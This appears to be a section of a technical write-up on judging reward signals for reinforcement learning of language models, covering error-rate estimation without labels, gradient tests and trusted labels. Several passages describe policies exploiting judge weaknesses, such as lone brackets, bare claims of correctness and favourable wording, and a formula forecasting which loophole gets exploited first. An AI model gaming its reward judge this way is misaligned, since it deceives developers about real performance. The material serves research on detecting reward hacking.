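### Why agreement can't show who is right

Suppose the outcome check and the judge each return pass or fail. The log then contains four frequencies: both accept, only the check accepts, only the judge accepts, and both reject. These add up to 1, so only three are independent. They depend on at least five unknowns (the true pass rate p and each signal's false-positive and false-negative rates), so the log alone can't determine all of them.

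In the running example, the frequencies are 1/8, 1/8, 1/8 and 5/8. One explanation is that the check is always right, while the judge rejects half of the correct responses and accepts a sixth of the wrong ones. Another is that the judge is always right and the check makes errors at those same rates. Both explanations reproduce all four frequencies with a true pass rate of 25%. The developer should drop the judge if the first is true, but train on the judge alone if the second is.

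The correlation between the verdicts doesn't help. If their errors are independent once we know whether a response is correct, then

Cov(check, judge) = p(1 − p) · J_check · J_judge

where each J is a Youden index. In the example this is 0.0625 = 0.1875 × 1/3, and the data reveal only the product. Even a change over time is hard to interpret. If the pass rate rises from 50% to 90%, the covariance falls by 64% although neither signal has changed.

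### Two prompt sets with different pass rates

Medical researchers face the same problem when they evaluate two diagnostic tests without a reliable reference. Hui and Walter (1980), in *Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests*, solved it by applying both tests to two populations with different rates of disease. The equivalent here is to split the prompts into an easy set and a hard set. Each set provides three free frequencies, so the two sets together provide six. There are also six unknowns, because the second set adds only its own pass rate to the five unknowns of the first.

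The method assumes that the two pass rates differ, that each signal has the same error rates in both sets, and that the two signals' errors are independent given whether the response is correct.

The solution takes a few lines. Let a₁ and a₂ be the check's acceptance rates in the two sets, b₁ and b₂ the judge's, and C₁ and C₂ the covariances between their verdicts. A signal's acceptance rate is its false-positive rate plus J·p, so the false-positive rate cancels when we subtract one set from the other:

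a₁ − a₂ = J_check · (p₁ − p₂) and b₁ − b₂ = J_judge · (p₁ − p₂)

Dividing each covariance by the product of these two differences also removes both Youden indices:

xₖ = Cₖ / [ (a₁ − a₂)(b₁ − b₂) ] = pₖ(1 − pₖ) / (p₁ − p₂)²

These are two equations for the two pass rates, and their solution is

p₁ − p₂ = 1 / √( 1 + 2(x₁ + x₂) + (x₁ − x₂)² ) and p₁ + p₂ = 1 − (x₁ − x₂)(p₁ − p₂)

A second solution has the opposite sign for p₁ − p₂ and swaps "correct" and "wrong". We can rule it out by assuming that the check is better than chance.

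In this invented example, the error rates of the check and the judge can be calculated without labeling any responses. On easy prompts the check accepts 54% of responses, the judge accepts 62%, and both accept 48.6%. On hard prompts the figures are 18%, 34% and 16.2%. The acceptance rates therefore differ between easy and hard prompts by 0.36 for the check and 0.28 for the judge. Dividing the covariances, 0.1512 and 0.1008, by the product of these differences gives x₁ = 1.5 and x₂ = 1. The true pass rates therefore differ by 0.4 and add up to 0.8, so they are 60% and 20%. The Youden indices are 0.36/0.4 = 0.9 for the check and 0.28/0.4 = 0.7 for the judge, and the error rates follow from these indices and the acceptance and pass rates.

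The next table shows what the same formulas give when an assumption fails. In the third column, the judge and the check reject the same 10% of correct responses, perhaps because of unusual notation. In the fourth, the judge rejects 10% of correct responses on easy prompts and 40% on hard ones.

| | Estimate when the assumptions hold (true values) | Estimate with shared errors | Estimate when the judge is worse on hard prompts |
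|---|---|---|---|
| Pass rate, easy / hard | 60% / 20% | 52.5% / 17.5% | 55% / 11% |
| Check, false positives | 0% | 0% | 9.5% |
| Check, false negatives | 10% | −3% | 10% |
| Judge, false positives | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Judge, false negatives | 10% | 0% | 4% |

The estimates miss most shared errors, because when both signals reject a correct response, the method counts it as incorrect. The slightly negative rate is a warning sign, but software that restricts rates to between 0 and 1 would hide it by reporting zero. The fourth column is more misleading because every number in it is plausible. The judge's weakness on hard prompts appears there as false positives by the check, which made none.

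Real judges violate these assumptions badly. Splitting by difficulty breaks the constant-error assumption if a judge rejects far more correct responses on hard problems than on easy ones, as in the case Gupta and Joshi cite. Comparing an early checkpoint with a late one has the same problem, because the same judge caught far fewer wrong answers from stronger generators. Splitting by topic at similar difficulty would keep the error rates steadier, but the pass rates would then hardly differ, so the formula would divide by a number close to zero.

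Rollouts for the same prompt are also correlated, so they provide less information than the same number of independent rollouts would. Gupta and Joshi report an intraclass correlation of 0.53 for checker failures. At that correlation, eight rollouts for a prompt provide as much information as 8/(1 + 7 × 0.53), or about 1.7, independent ones.

Adding a third signal, such as a second judge, would also give as many free frequencies as unknowns, seven of each. But this again requires the signals' errors to be independent, and language-model judges tend to make the same mistakes.

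### What repeated scoring misses

Scoring the same output repeatedly detects only the judge noise that varies between calls. In Zheng and colleagues' travel-plan test, Gemini-3-Flash gave an unchanged plan the same score every time, but its scores shifted when only the presentation changed. Repeated scoring misses such errors, which a policy can learn to exploit.

Scoring a reworded version of the response can reveal some of these errors, also without labels. Gupta and Joshi describe a policy, trained with GRPO against a process reward model, that lost 43% of its gain in reward when researchers rephrased its responses. That part of the gain came from the wording, unless the rephrasing also damaged the content. The remaining 57% may not be real improvement, because rewording doesn't correct an error such as a misused theorem, and the reward model may still miss it.

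A developer can also test with inputs whose correct verdict is known in advance. A check should accept the reference answer in any equivalent notation, and a judge should reject an answer that consists of a single bracket. Gupta and Joshi cite tests that used single symbols and stock opening phrases as answers. The average false-positive rate was 80.6% for Llama-3-70B and 14.6% for GPT-4o. These tests reveal real weaknesses, but they don't show how often the policy's outputs will trigger them.

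### How well gradient tests predict training

A gradient test checks whether a reward's update points in the right direction, without a training run. Singh and colleagues examined two such tests, using their step-level reward from sampled continuations. Both tests need an estimate of the gradient of expected accuracy as a reference. Singh and colleagues computed this estimate from separate continuations that the outcome check had marked right or wrong. This method needs no labels beyond the answer key, but it assumes that the check is right, and a wrong key would distort the reference too.

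The alignment test compares the update with the reference after removing the part of each that reweighting whole responses could produce. It then takes the cosine between what remains. A judge that gives one score per response produces only the removed part, so the test works only for judges that score steps.

The step-level reward passed easily. Over four probes with separate samples, its average cosine with the reference was 0.84, compared with about zero when the same credits were shuffled within each response. In training, however, it made no clear difference at low weights, and a weight of 5 lowered performance by 12.4 points.

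Singh and colleagues then repeated the alignment test during training, in two runs with the high weight. The cosine stayed between 0.969 and 1.000 while accuracy fell from 25% to 12%. Two measurements that need no labels did change. The entropy of the policy's output, a measure of its variety, rose from 0.21 to 0.58, and the policy's distance from its starting point was about 30 times that of the low-weight runs. Response length barely changed, so monitoring length alone would not have revealed the problem.

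The other test, gradient efficiency, also accounts for noise. Let u be the update and h the reference gradient. A step of size η improves accuracy by at least η·E⟨u, h⟩ − (L/2)·η²·E|u|² on average, where L limits how fast the gradient can change. Choosing the best η gives

(E⟨u, h⟩)² / (2L · E|u|²)

This is proportional to the efficiency that Singh and colleagues measured. Scoring each cut with four continuations was 1.56 times as efficient per update as the outcome reward alone. But the continuations made up 91% of all generated tokens, so per token it was only 0.145 times as efficient.

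Per token, the test correctly ranked versions with one, two and four continuations. It predicted accuracy less well. Singh and colleagues extrapolated from efficiency to the final result for five rewards, and the predictions were 0.8 to 1.8 points too high. These errors were at least as large as the gains they hoped to detect. The test describes one ideal step at the starting policy, while training takes many steps with a different optimizer as the policy changes.

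The share of uniform groups shows how often the outcome reward provides no training signal, but reducing that share doesn't guarantee better results. In one set of experiments, a filter that chose prompts with a predicted pass rate near 50% raised the share of mixed groups by 8 to 19 points in every setting with the standard learning rate. Accuracy rose in only some of those settings, and not in the ones where mixed groups increased most.

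Dividing by the group's standard deviation can also change the expected direction of gradients computed from graded judge scores. *GradAlign* (Yang, Du and colleagues, 2026) proves that this division preserves the expected direction of each prompt's gradient if rewards are 0 or 1, and gives a counterexample for rewards with more values. In groups of two, for example, the better response gets +1 and the worse one −1, however large the gap, so the update favors a response that usually wins by a little over one that occasionally wins by a lot. A gradient test on a graded judge should therefore use the same normalization as the training run, and even a perfect judge may not give a cosine of 1.

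### Forecasting which error the policy will exploit

A judge may have many weaknesses, and the policy can exploit only those that it encounters. Lyu, Zhou and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, predict the first one from two measurements made before training. The propensity is how often the starting policy produces a pattern, such as a lone bracket or a bare claim that the answer is correct. The false-positive rate is how often the judge accepts it. Their product is the exposure:

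exposure = responses per step × propensity × false-positive rate

If a pattern appears in 2% of responses and the judge accepts it 60% of the time, it receives about three rewards per step of 256 responses.

Lyu and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with GRPO in 36 main runs against seven judges, with the judge's verdict as the only reward. The policy exploited a pattern in 12 runs. The first pattern it exploited had the highest exposure in all 12, the highest false-positive rate in six, and the highest propensity in two.

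Six further runs each gave the policy two patterns, chosen so that exposure predicted a different winner from one of the other two measures, propensity or false-positive rate. Exposure predicted the winner correctly in all six. In four of these runs, the winning pattern was 3.6 to 5.6 times as common as the other but less likely to get past the judge.

The judge's accuracy on ordinary answers did not predict whether the policy would exploit it. One verifier had an accuracy of 0.979 on these answers, but the policy exploited it in all three runs on hard prompts. The policy exploited its parent model, which had an accuracy of 0.933, in only one. The more accurate verifier accepted a lone bracket as an answer on 63% of problems, compared with 13% for the parent.

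Exposure also roughly predicted when exploitation would begin. In the main runs, the policy had collected between 234 and 804 rewards for a pattern before it began exploiting it, so doubling the exposure roughly halved the delay. This prediction applies only to the first exploited pattern. In several runs, another pattern that the judge accepted more often later replaced it.

All the exploitation occurred on hard prompts. In the first ten steps, the vulnerable judges accepted about a fifth of responses there, compared with about two thirds on easy prompts, so each accepted exploit got around 2.6 times the advantage. A second score takes this into account. With q as the judge's acceptance rate for the starting policy's responses, it is

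propensity × (false-positive rate − q) / √( q(1 − q) )

This quantity is positive only if the judge accepts the pattern more often than it accepts the policy's average response. It identified the same winners and better predicted which patterns would remain harmless.

Egashira and colleagues' forecast multiplies a trigger's frequency by its conditional advantage, so it requires true rewards. Exposure can be measured without them because the patterns contain no answer and are wrong by construction. Its main limitation is that the developer has to list these patterns in advance, and no such list includes a persuasive wrong solution. Only 19 of 174,760 responses from the original model contained one of the patterns, so Lyu and colleagues planted them through fine-tuning.

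No run combined the judge with an outcome check. If the two rewards were added, with weight λ on the judge, an exploit would get only λ, while a correct response that both signals accept would get 1 + λ. Exposure should therefore matter most in groups where every response fails the outcome check, and it would make sense to measure the propensity to exploit the judge on those prompts.

### What a few trusted labels add

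By labeling a sample of responses from each cell of the agreement table, the developer can calculate every error rate, including the rates of errors that both signals share. Without an assumption of independence, the pass rate and the joint error rates make seven unknowns. The log provides three numbers, and the labels provide the other four, which are the shares of correct responses in each cell. The error rates follow from these shares and the cell frequencies. A hundred labeled responses in a cell, each to a different prompt, determine its share to within about 10 percentage points.

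Trusted labels can also provide a direction. Yang and colleagues compute the policy gradient on a small validation set with reliable answers, and then train on the problems whose own gradients have the highest cosine with it. In one experiment, they replaced the rewards on half of the training problems with coin flips and counted how many of these corrupted problems each method selected:

| Selection method | Corrupted at step 0 | Corrupted at step 100 | Test accuracy |
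|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine with the trusted gradient | 17.8% | 29.9% | 44.4% |
| Gradient similarity within the training set | 33.5% | 47.5% | 39.1% |
| Random | 50% | 50% | 37.2% |
| Pass rate closest to 50% | 81.8% | 87.1% | 15.2% |

The second method uses gradients but no trusted labels, and by step 100 it was barely better than chance at avoiding corrupted problems. Choosing problems with pass rates near 50% backfired because random 50/50 rewards produce the same pass rate. The trusted gradient also became less selective over time, so it reduces the damage from bad rewards but does not remove those rewards.

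In a second experiment, very few labels were enough to improve the policy's accuracy on a number puzzle that made up about 12% of the training data. Accuracy was 32.7% with 10 validation problems and 34.0% with 100, compared with 28.2% for the method without trusted labels. But the validation problems have to resemble the target task. Yang and colleagues report about 65% extra computation, although their formula gives 52% with the settings they list.

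The same trusted gradient could be used to check the sign of g* · g_disagree, which determines whether to ignore the judge on disagreements. Neither study tested this, and the alignment results from Singh and colleagues suggest that a favorable sign would be weak evidence.

A fixed set of trusted cases can also show when a judge has stopped being useful. Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Verifine*, train models that explain and plan driving maneuvers, with a learned judge as the reward. Human experts selected and checked a set of anchor scenarios, and a separate judge scores the policy's responses to them against human annotations. At each check, the system compares the change in the training judge's reward with the change in the anchor score:

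gap = | change in judge reward − change in anchor score |

If the gap is large or the anchor score stops improving, the system asks people about uncertain, inconsistent or high-impact cases and revises the judge's grading instructions.

After training with the first version of the judge, the anchor-style reasoning score rose from 60.6 to 67.3, but the error in the planned path, which is measured without a judge, grew from 1.05 to 1.11 meters. The reasoning score alone would not have shown this problem. With the third version, the reasoning score reached 71.6 and the path error fell to 1.03 meters. The selection of training data changed along with the judge, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the better judge. The anchor scorer is also a learned model and could share errors with the judge it is used to check.

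Wang and colleagues asked which problems are worth labeling if a developer can afford labels for only 20% of them. On the other problems, the reward came from the policy's own majority answer, which works like a judge that shares the policy's mistakes. The table gives average accuracy over six mathematics benchmarks:

| Labels | Qwen3 1.7B | Qwen3 4B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23.2% | 32.0% | 36.5% |
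| Random 20% | 22.9% | 32.2% | 35.5% |
| 20% with the most misleading rewards | 22.8% | 35.0% | 39.5% |
| 20% chosen by a classifier, doubtful problems dropped | 25.7% | 37.1% | 43.6% |
| All | 26.7% | 41.1% | 44.6% |

Labeling a random 20% of problems barely helped, and training still collapsed. Training on only the labeled problems worked better than training on all of them, so the wrong majority answers must have outweighed the labels.

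The third row selects the problems where the advantages from the majority answer are furthest from the true ones:

gap = √( Σᵢ (Aᵢ − Âᵢ)² )

This largely prevented collapse, though it didn't raise the smallest model's score. But calculating the gap requires the labels the developer is trying to avoid buying. CARE, the method in the fourth row, trains small classifiers during the run to predict the gap from the policy's internal states, response lengths and the distribution of its answers. It also drops problems that look unreliable but not worth a label. With the two larger models, about 25% of problems kept the majority answer, 20% got labels and 55% were dropped. In an ablation, choosing which problems to label at random gave worse results, so the targeting helped, but part of the gain over the other rows comes from removing bad rewards. Labeling 20% of this dataset means labeling about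 3,500 problems, far more than the 10 to 100 that Yang and colleagues needed for a direction.

A developer who has both an outcome check and a judge can calculate a similar gap without labels by comparing the two sets of advantages. In the running example, the gap is 3.1, and the largest possible value for eight rollouts is 5.7. Groups with a large gap are sensible candidates for a manual check because it matters most there which signal is right. But the gap is zero when both signals make the same mistake, so part of the labeling budget should go to randomly chosen groups where the two agree.
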